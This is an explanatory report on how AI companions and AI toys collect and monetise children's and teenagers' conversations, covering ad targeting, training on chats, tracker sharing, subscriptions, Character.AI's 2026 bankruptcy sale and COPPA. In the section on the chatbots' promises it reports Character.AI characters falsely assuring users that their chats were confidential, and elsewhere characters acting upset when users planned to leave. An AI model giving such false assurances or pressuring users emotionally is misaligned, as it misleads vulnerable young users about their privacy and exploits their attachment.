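Teenagers are less likely than younger children to believe that a machine has a mind. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, introduced 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, to a humanoid robot for 15 minutes and then interviewed them. Most thought that the robot had feelings, could be a friend and could keep a secret, but the 15-year-olds believed this less often. The study predates language models, and a hidden person controlled the robot. The interviews came right after an experimenter had shut the robot in a closet while it protested that it was scared, which may have made the children more sympathetic.

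Fifteen-year-olds are less likely than younger children to believe a chatbot has a mind, but some confide in companion chatbots because no person is there. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers, and paraphrased the posts to protect the writers. One user could say things to a Character.AI chatbot because no real person could judge them. Another found it less awkward to try out new pronouns with a chatbot than with a person, and a third found panic easier to describe as a scene in a role-play.

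These users felt safe from embarrassment, but the company still receives what they say. Some teenagers are aware that a company runs the character. One stopped using a platform that asked for a face scan to verify age, for fear of being hacked or identified.

Knowing that a chatbot is artificial doesn't prevent attachment. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as though it would hurt the chatbot, and some chatbot characters acted upset when a user planned to be away. A teenager can therefore talk freely because the chatbot isn't a person and still find the kind of comfort a person would give.

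The Reddit posts can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, and a language model guessed the writers' ages from the text. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they used AI companions for social interaction or emotional connection. For the paper's own study, 11 users aged 13 to 21 donated 253 Character.AI conversations, some of which took up to 40 minutes to read. The paper also cites research in which young people still relied mainly on humans for subjects as serious as suicidal thoughts.

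### What researchers have not measured

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how much personal information children disclose to an AI toy now on sale. A good test would give similar families one of two versions of the same toy, one that asks personal questions and remembers the answers and one that does neither. After several weeks, researchers would count the private facts in each group's transcripts. This would let them separate the effect of the design from children's ordinary chattiness, which existing toy studies can't do.

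Existing studies collected some of the data needed to answer this question but used it for other purposes. Dangol and colleagues collected conversation logs from Curio's app and analysed how children played and coped with breakdowns. The eight children in that study also had adults beside them, shared the toys in small groups and already knew the researchers well. Xiao and colleagues had thousands of messages, but sorted them by what the children were testing and set aside greetings and related social talk. The toy makers have much better data, such as the chat logs Bondu left exposed, which came from homes where no researcher was watching.

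## How the records earn money

A company can make money from a child's conversation with a toy or chatbot in five ways. It can charge an advertiser to reach a child who has mentioned dragons, or charge a film studio to have the toy bring up its dragon film. It can train its software on the transcript instead of buying speech data. It can pass the record to another company. It can sell the family more time with a toy that the child now regards as a friend.

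Privacy policies permit much more commercial use of the records than anyone has observed, and campaigners allege even more. There is the least evidence about minors, partly because the most detailed technical audits were not designed to test children's accounts.

### Advertising chosen from conversations

The company that holds the record of a conversation can label the speaker, for example as "interested in pets", and charge advertisers to reach everyone with that label. Advertisers can then profit from the conversation without reading it.

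*Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether Amazon did this with its Echo speakers. The researchers invented nine users, each with one interest, such as fashion, pets, dating or wine, and gave each a new Echo, an Amazon account and a separate internet address. They installed the 50 most-reviewed Alexa apps in each user's category, then had a computer voice speak the sample commands each app listed. A tenth user, the control, had an Echo with no apps and never spoke to it.

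To find out what advertisers knew about these users, the researchers recorded their bids for advertising space. Advertisers usually bid more for a visitor they know something about. Many websites auction their advertising space while the page loads, and on some of them the bids pass through the visitor's browser, where anyone with the right software can read them. The researchers logged each of the ten users' browsers in to that user's Amazon account and visited 200 such websites, at the same time and from the same place for every user. They made six rounds of visits after installing the apps and another 25 after talking to the speakers.

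Installing the apps made no visible difference to the bids, but talking to them did. The median bid for the pet lover was about five times the control's, and six of the nine users drew significantly higher bids than the control. The abstract reports bids up to 30 times higher, but that figure compares the highest bids for the health and fitness user with the control's average, and that user's bids as a whole were not significantly higher than the control's.

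The researchers also asked Amazon for the data it held on each user. Amazon had labelled the fashion user as interested in "Fashion" and "Beauty & Personal Care", but it returned labels for only three of the nine users. The health and fitness user, who had used an air-quality app, saw an Amazon advertisement for a dehumidifier seven times, and none of the others saw it. Forty-one outside companies matched their own user identifiers with Amazon's, and those companies also matched identifiers with 247 more, so information about a user could reach many companies.

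According to Iqbal and colleagues, Amazon targeted advertising using the record of which apps a person had talked to, and did not directly use the voice recordings for advertising at the time. After the researchers released their findings, Amazon changed its Alexa privacy pages to say that it uses people's interactions with Alexa to target advertising. The study therefore improved Amazon's disclosure to customers, but it contains no evidence that Amazon stopped using their interactions this way.

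None of the ten users was a child or used Alexa's children's mode. A child who talks to the family's ordinary Echo presumably adds to the profile of the parent who owns the account.

A later audit, *Echoes of Privacy* (2024), tested voice assistants with 24,530 spoken queries over 20 months. It confirmed that Amazon and Google built profiles from users' speech. It found no evidence that Apple's Siri did, although Apple's privacy policy discloses the practice. Google guessed users' demographics and kept revising its guesses. Alexa's profile labels came mainly from explicit commands connected with Amazon shopping, so a child's conversation about dragons would probably have affected the advertising profile less than an order for a dragon costume.

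### Meta's rule for teenagers

Meta (2025), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's text and voice chats with its AI features to choose which advertisements and posts they see. Someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for hiking boots. Meta promised not to use conversations about health, religion, sexual orientation, politics and a few other subjects for advertising. Roytburg (2025) reported that the change covers Meta's assistant on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger and in its Ray-Ban Display glasses. The Independent's *Meta to target ads based on your conversations with its AI chatbot* adds that users could not opt out, and that Meta excluded the UK, the European Union and South Korea at launch.

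Meta's announcement does not mention teenagers. Teenagers can talk to Meta's AI assistant but not to the invented characters on its platforms, according to *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. In *Continuing to Create Age-Appropriate Ad Experiences for Teens* (2023), Meta promised to choose teenagers' advertisements using only their age and location, and to ignore what they had liked or followed. If that rule still stands and extends to chats, a 15-year-old who talks about hiking should not get boot advertisements as a result. But Meta wrote the rule months before it launched its AI assistants, and it is unclear whether the rule covers them.

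The 2023 rule also covers only advertisements. Meta now uses chats to choose posts and videos, so a teenager's conversations could still shape a feed that keeps them scrolling past advertisements chosen by age and location. Meta already sorts teenagers' chats by subject, and parents who supervise an account can see up to ten topics their child has asked the assistant about in the past week. An advertising system would need the same kind of sorting, but the parents' tool doesn't show that Meta uses the topics to sell anything.

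Facts about a younger child can reach the system through an adult. If a parent asks Meta AI what to buy a six-year-old who likes dragons, the rule for teenagers does not apply because the user is an adult, and the parent may well see advertisements related to dragons. According to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, Facebook's revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user.

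In October 2025, 36 organisations asked the FTC to make Meta suspend the plan. EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025) criticises the agency for putting on hold its 2023 proposal to bar Meta from making money from minors' data, except for limited security purposes. Without such an order, the limit on advertising to teenagers is a company rule that Meta can change.

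### ChatGPT's rule for under-18s

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, to adults on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. By August it had extended them to several other countries, including the UK, Japan and Brazil. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches advertisements to the subject of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to advertisements. A person looking for recipes might see an advertisement for a meal kit. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, so OpenAI can earn money from a conversation without sharing it outside the company.

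If users turn off personalisation, ChatGPT stops using old chats and stored memories to select advertisements, but it still uses the current conversation.

OpenAI's rule on minors is clearer than Meta's. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, the company shows no advertisements in accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. It identifies these accounts using the age a user gives and a prediction based on signs such as the times of day the person uses ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss. OpenAI therefore analyses teenagers' use of ChatGPT partly to keep advertisements away from them. Teenagers the software mistakes for adults will still get advertisements, and OpenAI does not state how often that happens.

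In February, OpenAI limited its advertising test to logged-in adults, but by October it was also showing advertisements to people who had not logged in. It described these as appropriate for all audiences. The rule for minors depends on having an account, so a ten-year-old who opens ChatGPT on the family laptop without one can see an advertisement.

Each company's rules are its own description of its systems. A researcher could check them much as Iqbal and colleagues checked Amazon, by having simulated accounts for a 15-year-old and a 35-year-old hold the same conversations about hiking.

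### Promotion spoken by the agent

My Friend Cayla told every child the same scripted things about Disney. A toy with a language model could use the current conversation and any stored memories to time a recommendation. For example, it could suggest a dragon film just after a child has said that nobody played with her today. A film studio could pay for the recommendation, or the toy's maker could use the same method to promote an upgrade.

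*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed the official advertising documentation for mainstream AI assistants as of May 2026 and found that most of the advertisements described were labelled and kept separate from the assistant's reply. Meta disclosed no paid placement in Meta AI's answers. OpenAI states that its advertisements run on separate systems and do not influence what ChatGPT writes. This documentation shows only what the companies disclose, and it covers general chatbots, not toys.

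In recent tests, the closest toys came to a sales pitch was promoting their maker's own content. Common Sense Media found that some toys marketed as an alternative to screens steered children towards paid videos. They may have done this through a menu on the toy's screen or in its app rather than a spoken recommendation.

If toys start to recommend products aloud, regulators will find it hard to apply the usual rules. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) observes that disclosure requirements become harder to enforce once sponsored text is part of a reply written for one user. A chatbot on a screen can print "sponsored" beside an advertisement, but a toy would have to say the word aloud, and a four-year-old would probably not know what it meant.

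### Training and improving models

A company can benefit from conversations without selling them by using them for training. This improves its product or saves it the cost of collecting data another way. Training can use much more information than an advertising label contains, because a model may learn from the whole exchange, and some companies reserve the right to use voice recordings, images or uploaded files as well.

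For King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, the researchers read 28 policies, help pages and notices from six American developers, most of them as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. On minors, the companies differed:

| Developer and chatbot | Minors' accounts | Training on minors' chats |
|---|---|---|
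| Amazon (Nova) | Unclear; the paper contradicts itself | No separate statement |
| Anthropic (Claude) | None allowed, but no age check at sign-up | Stated that it collects no data from under-18s |
| Google (Gemini) | Allowed, including under-13s from May 2025 | At ages 13 to 18, only if the user opts in |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Allowed from 13 | No separate statement |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Allowed | Excluded logged-in users under 18 |
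| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Allowed from 13 | No separate statement |

King and colleagues count four developers that appear to train on children's chats. One is Google, whose teenage users had to agree first. For the other three, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers inferred the practice from the absence of any exception for minors. This inference is reasonable, since a company that exempted minors would have good reason to say so, as Microsoft did. But it does not establish that OpenAI trained a model on a particular 14-year-old's chats.

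The policies also change quickly. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained only on chats from users who had opted in. It then began training on chats unless the user opts out, a change that was added to the paper just before publication. The table therefore records policies as of 2025, and any company's terms may have changed since.

When companies use conversations for training, people can also end up reading them. Google and OpenAI both disclosed that human reviewers read some chats. Google kept the reviewed chats for three years by default, compared with 18 months for the rest. King and colleagues cite press interviews with contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta and routinely saw information that identified the user.

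Model developers are less likely to train on what children say to AI toys than on what they type into chatbots, because developers generally exclude business customers' data from training unless the customer opts in. If a toy maker buys access to a model as a business, that exclusion should cover what a child says to the toy, though it might not cover the same sentence typed by a teenager into an ordinary ChatGPT account. The toy maker can still train on its own copy of the data. Miko's policy, for instance, allows the company to use transcripts to improve its voice recognition.

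Common Sense Media states that many AI toy companies use children's data to improve AI models, but it names no company and gives no evidence. The best evidence that a company has used children's recordings this way is the FTC's 2023 accusation that Amazon kept such recordings partly to improve Alexa.

### Partners, trackers and data brokers

A company can share a record without selling it. For example, it may send data to a firm that hosts its servers or counts its visitors, and it usually pays that firm. The question is what else the recipient may do with the data.

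In *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues measured what 20 popular chatbot websites sent to other companies. They opened a new account on each, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded the traffic. Seventeen of the 20 sent information to at least one outside company. Three of them (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, which lets a website's owner replay what a visitor saw on screen. All three sites' privacy policies named some recipients of data but not Clarity.

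Two of the websites, Character.AI and PolyBuzz, let users talk to invented characters. Neither sent out the text of the conversation in this test. Both sent Meta an advertising cookie, a code that helps Meta recognise the same browser on other websites, and both sent the web address of the chat to at least one outside company. Character.AI also sent the user's email address to two firms that help it track errors and test new features. An advertising company could learn from this kind of data that somebody talks to companion chatbots, but not what they talk about. The address of a chat reveals more on websites where anyone with the link can open the conversation.

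Jazlan and colleagues sent each chatbot one message, looked only at websites, not phone apps, and do not report testing a minor's account. Their most encouraging result is that, in the private or temporary modes some chatbots offer, they saw no conversation content or user identity go to any outside company.

Fairplay warns that AI toy makers "may" sell family data for targeted advertising to data brokers, which buy and resell personal information. Common Sense Media asserts that the business model of many AI toys depends on making money from children's data, either by selling it or by training models on it. Neither group names a toy maker that has sold a child's conversations to a broker. Miko's policy refers to advertising partners, which suggests that it could share some data with them but doesn't show that it sells any. A firm that bought one of these companies could also acquire its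 whole archive of chats.

### Selling more time with the toy

Subscriptions need the least data of the five ways to earn money, because a maker only has to track usage time to charge for extra hours. The evidence for them is also the most direct, because Common Sense Media tested toys made for children, using accounts set to children's ages.

Some toys allow 30 free hours a month, or about an hour a day. Many children will never use that much, and those who do are probably among the most attached to the toy. Some toys did not work until the tester entered credit card details for a free trial, and Common Sense Media shows a screen from Bondu as an example. Some also had virtual coins, gems and bonuses that encouraged children to keep playing and to want paid extras.

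Common Sense Media regards companionship as the real business model. Companies present the toys as friends who are always available, then charge for that availability. In the organisation's poll, 22% of parents wanted an AI toy to be a companion for their child and 56% did not.

The tests show that toys tell children they are their friends and that makers charge for more conversation. They can't show that a maker designed the friendship to sell subscriptions, which would take internal documents or sales figures. Makers may also cap conversation because they pay for speech recognition and a language model with each reply, so a very talkative child could eventually cost more than the maker earned from selling the toy.

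A subscription might protect children's data by giving the maker an income that doesn't depend on advertisers. ChatGPT's more expensive plans carry no advertisements. But a company can charge for subscriptions and sell advertising too. Subscribers to ChatGPT's Go plan pay every month and can still see advertisements.

For the five routes, the evidence compares as follows:

| Route | Documented | Permitted or left open | Alleged | Strength of evidence for minors |
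|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising chosen from conversations | Amazon used adults' Alexa activity; Meta and OpenAI openly use chats | Meta's announcement does not mention teenagers; OpenAI's rule misses logged-out children | That Meta's plan exposes minors to manipulation | Weak, though strong for adults |
| Promotion spoken by the agent | Cayla's scripted Disney lines | A toy maker could promote its own upgrades | That toys will make personal pitches to children | Moderate for Cayla, where payment is unproven; weak for AI toys |
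| Training and improving models | Several developers disclose training on users' chats | Google allowed it for teenagers who opted in; three developers stated no exception for minors | That many AI toy makers do it; that Amazon did it with children's recordings | Moderate for Amazon; weak for AI toys |
| Sharing with partners or brokers | 17 of 20 chatbot websites sent data to other companies | Miko's policy refers to advertising partners | That toy makers sell conversations to brokers | Weak for sharing; very weak for sale to brokers |
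| Selling subscriptions | Usage caps, card details before use and paid videos in children's toys | Makers could use transcripts to time an offer | That makers create attachment in order to sell | Strong for the charges; weak for the motive |

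## The sale of Character.AI's chat records in bankruptcy

When a company that stores conversations goes bankrupt, it can sell them with its other assets to pay its creditors. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. On 2 December it announced a buyer for its app, its AI models and most of its users' chats. As of 5 December the sale still needed approval from the bankruptcy judge, Brendan Shannon, who was due to hear arguments on 7 and 8 December.

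Character.AI was open to teenagers but not made for young children, so most of the minors in its records are probably teenagers, though some may be younger. Some of its characters came from children's cartoons, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Kentucky's attorney general has alleged that the company failed to get verifiable parental consent for users under 13, as Jones recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026).

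### From the filing to the opening bid

The company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. At least seven families had also sued it over suicides or mental harm that they attributed to its chatbots, and Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that these lawsuits hastened its decline. It still had 12 million monthly users worldwide, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform, according to a court filing.

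Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company deal with its debts under court supervision, often by selling assets. In the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets "free and clear", so that a buyer would not inherit old debts and claims. It planned an auction. Before such an auction, a bankrupt company usually signs up an opening bidder, called a stalking horse, whose offer sets the minimum price.

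Disney made the opening bid for one package, offering $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Character.AI lists no accounts or chats among the things Disney would get. The chats are in a second package, which covers the platform.

On 14 October, 39 states and the District of Columbia notified the court that they might challenge any sale. Several had been investigating Character.AI and had identified potential violations of privacy and consumer law. They pointed out that the company's restrictions on minors were voluntary, so a new owner could lift them. They also wanted any buyer to honour users' opt-outs (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*).

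The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, objected on 27 October and asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman. The ombudsman is an independent expert who advises the judge on what personal data a bankrupt company may sell and on what terms. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to a report summarised in *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The judge later ordered the appointment. By 18 November the Trustee had chosen Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, as Nguyen reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026), a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice.

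Meanwhile the company was seeking a buyer for the platform. On 5 November it filed a template contract for bidders that left out all nine of the states' conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). On 14 November it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder, which offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some of the company's liabilities.

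The bidder, Smirks and Pangs, had existed for one day. Character Technologies asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy to competitors, as Hong reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026). The judge let the bid open the auction only if the backer was named. Dupré identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

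### What the platform's records contain

According to the states, the company holds records of more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million with a declared age under 18. The second figure misses teenagers who claimed to be adults, so the true number of minors is probably higher.

The records are unusually revealing, even for chatbot data. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) describes conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, some of them with characters posing as therapists or physicians. In others, characters drew children and adults into sexually explicit exchanges. The company links each chat to the user's profile and IP address, and potentially to other location data.

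It also holds risk scores for users it has flagged. These scores probably began as a safety measure, like the alert an AI toy sends when a child mentions self-harm. But they also sort users by vulnerability, so anyone with the scores could find vulnerable users without reading the chats.

The package includes the company's AI models, brand, website and phone apps. It also includes the company's accounts with advertising networks, according to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026). The buyer would therefore hold both the chats and working accounts for reaching advertisers. This does not show that the buyer plans to use old conversations to select advertisements, because an app's owner needs such accounts to run ordinary advertising.

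### What the chatbots promised

The Trustee's filing quotes a Character.AI chatbot's answer to users who ask whether their conversations are private. The chatbot described itself as "a safe, confidential space" and added, "I won’t share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay."

The states also cited, in their October notice, a conversation that testers from the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America had with a character posing as a therapist. The character told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me", and called this a promise.

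These quotations show that the chatbots could give such assurances, but not how often they did. The company's staff may not have written the words, since a language model playing a therapist tends to produce what a therapist would say, and therapists promise confidentiality. Unlike the chatbot, a real therapist usually has a legal duty to keep that promise.

Asking a chatbot whether a chat is private is a sensible thing for a teenager to do, but the chatbot's answer was wrong. The correct answer was in the privacy policy, which was also opaque, according to the Trustee.

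### Toysmart and the rules it produced

American bankruptcy law has special rules for customer data because of Toysmart.com, which sold educational toys online and promised in its privacy policy never to share customers' personal information with a third party. It closed in May 2000 and soon afterwards advertised its customer database for sale. The database included family profiles with children's names and birth dates.

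The FTC sued Toysmart in July 2000, arguing that a sale would make the promise deceptive. It also accused the company of collecting details from children under 13 through a dinosaur trivia contest without their parents' consent. The settlement allowed Toysmart to sell the data only with the whole website, and only to a buyer in a related business that would follow the privacy policy.

Dozens of states objected that even this broke the promise, and the bankruptcy judge declined to approve the settlement while there was no actual buyer to assess. In the end nobody bought the list. A Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 in early 2001 to have Toysmart destroy it. (Disney owned most of Toysmart, which makes its appearance in the Character.AI case a coincidence of sorts.)

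Congress wrote rules for such cases into the Bankruptcy Code in 2005. Section 363, which governs sales of a bankrupt company's property, now makes the outcome depend on the company's privacy policy. The court has to work through up to three questions:

1. Did the company give customers a policy that prohibits transferring their personal data to outsiders, and was that policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing? If not, the special restriction does not apply.
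2. If there was such a policy, is the proposed sale consistent with it? If so, the sale can go ahead under the ordinary rules.
3. If the sale is inconsistent with the policy, can the judge approve it anyway? The judge may do so only after the appointment of an ombudsman and a hearing, and only if nobody has shown that the sale would break some other law.

Under section 332, the Trustee appoints an ombudsman with no stake in the case, at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman can explain the privacy policy to the judge, describe what consumers would gain or lose from the sale, and propose alternatives that would do less harm to their privacy, such as excluding certain records or asking users for permission first.

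But an ombudsman cannot veto a sale. Bradley stresses in the *Hastings Law Journal* that the ombudsman only makes a recommendation and that the law covers only some bankruptcies. The ombudsman may also have little time. Thomson had 19 days between appointment and the first day of the hearing to assess a sale involving 21 million accounts.

The judge also has to consider people who are owed money. Gotberg (2025) told a US Senate committee that selling data in breach of a privacy policy can raise more for creditors, but only by sacrificing customers' privacy. Creditors have a claim against the company for repayment, customers have one for the privacy it promised, and the law gives these claims equal priority.

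### Does the policy allow the transfer?

Toysmart made an unconditional promise in its privacy policy, but most online privacy policies now let the company transfer personal data if it sells the business or goes bankrupt. The 2005 rules do little to restrain a company whose policy includes such a clause. According to *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025), the cryptocurrency lender Celsius argued after going bankrupt in 2022 that it needed no ombudsman because its sale would comply with its policy. The genetic testing company 23andMe made the same argument in 2025, according to Mondaq's *23andMe Bankruptcy Update*.

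Character Technologies also takes this position. Its policy permits the transfer of personal information if the company is sold. The states quote another line from the policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", and argue that the company is about to make such a sale.

The Trustee called the policy "ambiguous". The two statements are compatible if the promise not to sell personal information means that the company will not trade in the data while it runs the service, but may still transfer the service and its data to a new owner. The company's lawyers would probably read it that way. A 15-year-old who read only the first statement would reasonably have concluded that nobody could buy the chats.

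Section 363 applies to the privacy policy in force on the day of the filing, and Character Technologies had updated its policy on 1 July, while it was already trying to sell its assets. Someone who confided in a character in 2024 did so under an earlier version. It is unclear whether the July update changed the transfer clause, so the Trustee asked the company to produce the earlier versions and show how it had told users about any changes.

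The Bankruptcy Code's definition of personally identifiable information covers names, email addresses and similar details, as well as other information that would allow someone to identify or contact a person. This definition fits a shop's customer list well, but a company could argue that it does not cover a conversation with the name removed. Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology quoted by Smalley, warns that months of detailed chats can identify someone without a name. A chat that mentions a user's school, best friend and swimming club might identify them within a paragraph.

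### The signed contract and the states' objection

In the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November, Character Technologies made promises about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) found that the template had contained none of these promises. However, they were made to the buyer, concerned the company's past conduct and expired when the sale closed.

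The contract favored the buyer heavily over the users. It required a court order allowing the chats and account data to be transferred without anyone's further consent. The order also had to protect the buyer from liability for users' earlier interactions with the chatbots, and could not impose obligations the buyer had not accepted. The contract did not commit the buyer to any privacy or safety rules after the sale closed.

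This last omission is the strongest part of the states' case. When 23andMe argued that its privacy policy allowed a sale, it at least said any buyer would have to comply with the policy. In October, Saubestre had assumed that Character.AI's buyer would be similarly bound. If a company relies on its privacy policy to justify transferring the data, it is hard to see why the buyer should not have to follow that policy.

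The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia filed their objection in late November. They argued that the buyer could ignore users' requests to delete their data, and could resell the data or pass it to a related company without telling anyone. According to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America separately warned the judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats. Both warnings concern what the contract would let the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, do, and neither is evidence that it intends to do so.

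The attorneys general also distrusted the bidder. Its contract named no parent company or investors, and allowed foreign investors whose names only Character Technologies would learn. The contract required the bidder to hire only one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer, although the company had told the court that it had no ties to the bidder. The states complained that bidders had received information about the platform's safety failures and legal risks that the court had not received.

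The states asked the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder and to refuse it a $350,000 "break-up fee", which it would collect if the company sold to someone else. The judge approved the opening bid that week, after the company agreed to name the backer. The states' larger demand was that any sale exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and include conditions to protect the remaining users. They argued that bankruptcy does not excuse a company from other laws, including state consumer law and the federal rule against sharing personal information from children under 13 without verified parental permission.

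Some of their doubts concerned how the company had obtained the data. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this. The company does disclose that it trains on users' interactions, but that does not settle whether it had permission to use a particular child's. The states say in their filings that the company has assured the prospective buyer that it holds records showing the source of each model's training data and the consents behind it. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until someone has reviewed those records thoroughly. That seems a modest request, since the company says it already has the records.

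The attorneys general also asked the judge to exclude models trained on the sensitive data, because deleting a chat does not undo its influence on a model. They cited cases in which the FTC had made companies destroy such models.

### The company's case for moving the chats

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data to "a data buyer". It said Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running, and that user information would move with the platform so that people could still access their accounts, characters and chat histories.

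This is a good argument for people who still use Character.AI. Someone who has talked with a character for two hours a day for a year may care more about keeping the conversation than about which company stores it. If the sale fell through and the platform closed, they could lose the character and the chat history. A sale to a new operator is also quite different from a sale to a data broker, which would use the chats only as data.

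The argument is much weaker for people who have left. The company had 12 million monthly active users worldwide but more than 21 million accounts in the United States alone. Unless many people keep several accounts, at least nine million American accounts must be dormant. Their owners do not need uninterrupted access to old conversations, and many have probably forgotten the conversations exist.

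Saubestre proposes that customers should at least have to opt in before a buyer receives their data. The company could move a user's history only when that user next logs in and agrees. If Smirks and Pangs wants the chats only to serve existing users, it should lose little. A strong objection would suggest that it valued the records for some other reason.

### The auction and the accounts left out

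The auction was scheduled for 1 December, and the company announced the next day that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its separate licence for $20 million.

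The price is a poor guide to what the chats are worth. The $32 million comes to about $1.50 for each of the 21 million accounts, but it also covers the brand, the apps and the models. The company has not published a separate price for the data.

In its most important concession so far, the company also announced that it would not transfer under-18 users' accounts, or data associated with them, to Smirks and Pangs. This appears to meet much of the states' demand about children. If the company applied it to all 2.1 million declared minors, about 19 million American accounts would remain in the sale.

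How well this protects minors depends on how the company decides who is under 18. It may still treat a teenager who signed up as an adult as one. Someone who talked to a "therapist" character at 16 and is now 19 is no longer an under-18 user, so those chats might transfer with the account. The attorneys general anticipated this problem and objected to the sale of users' chats "created when they were minors", whatever the users' ages now.

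The company also did not say what it would do with the records it held back. A bankrupt company that has sold its platform has no obvious reason to keep two million minors' conversations, except perhaps as evidence in lawsuits. It may also soon have few staff left to keep them secure.

The sale still includes adults' sensitive chats. According to the announcement, the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, is "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of Character.AI, but the contract it signed in November did not require it to maintain any. The judge could make such a commitment binding in the order approving the sale, although the buyer might then reject the terms.

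If the judge approves, the company expects to complete both sales around 31 December. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs fails, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, would be entitled to buy the platform instead. In its assurance about under-18s' accounts, the company mentions only Smirks and Pangs.

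## What COPPA requires of a product that talks with children

COPPA requires companies to tell parents what they want to collect from a child under 13, get a parent's permission first, keep the data secure and eventually delete it. It does not ban companies from recording children or making money from what they say. Congress passed the law in 1998, and the FTC set out the detailed duties in the COPPA Rule. The latest version, the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. FTC staff estimate that about 6,140 companies are subject to the rule.

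A company can work out its duties by answering five questions in order: who the service is for, whether the data is personal information, what notice and consent the company needs, what it may do with the data, and when it must delete the data. The answers are very different for Ada's bear (the invented toy that keeps transcripts for 90 days) and for a general chatbot that an 11-year-old uses for homework.

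### Who the service is for

The FTC decides whether a service is child-directed by weighing its subject matter, characters, music, language and advertising, along with evidence about its actual and intended audience. The 2025 amendments added examples of that evidence, including marketing plans, user reviews and the ages of people who use similar products. Companies objected that they don't control reviews and that a competitor could plant false ones. The FTC replied that it might give such evidence little weight, but kept reviews on the list.

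Ada's bear is plainly child-directed, so its maker has to treat every user as a child. A "13+" label would not change that if the advertisements showed five-year-olds.

Some child-directed services, such as a quiz app for families, are not aimed mainly at children. The Rule calls these "mixed audience" and lets them ask for a user's age before collecting anything else, then apply COPPA only to users under 13. The question has to be neutral, so the form can't start with an adult's birth year already filled in.

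A general-audience service has duties under COPPA only once it has actual knowledge that a user is under 13, and it does not have to investigate users' ages. If an 11-year-old gives a general chatbot a false birth year, the company can usually treat her as the age she claimed. The company's obligations are less clear if she later types "I'm 11", because the Rule does not define actual knowledge. The company's software has processed the message, but perhaps no employee has read it.

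Part of a general service can also be child-directed, as Alexa's children's mode is. A preschool cartoon character offered on a companion platform might count, although suitability for children is not enough to make something child-directed.

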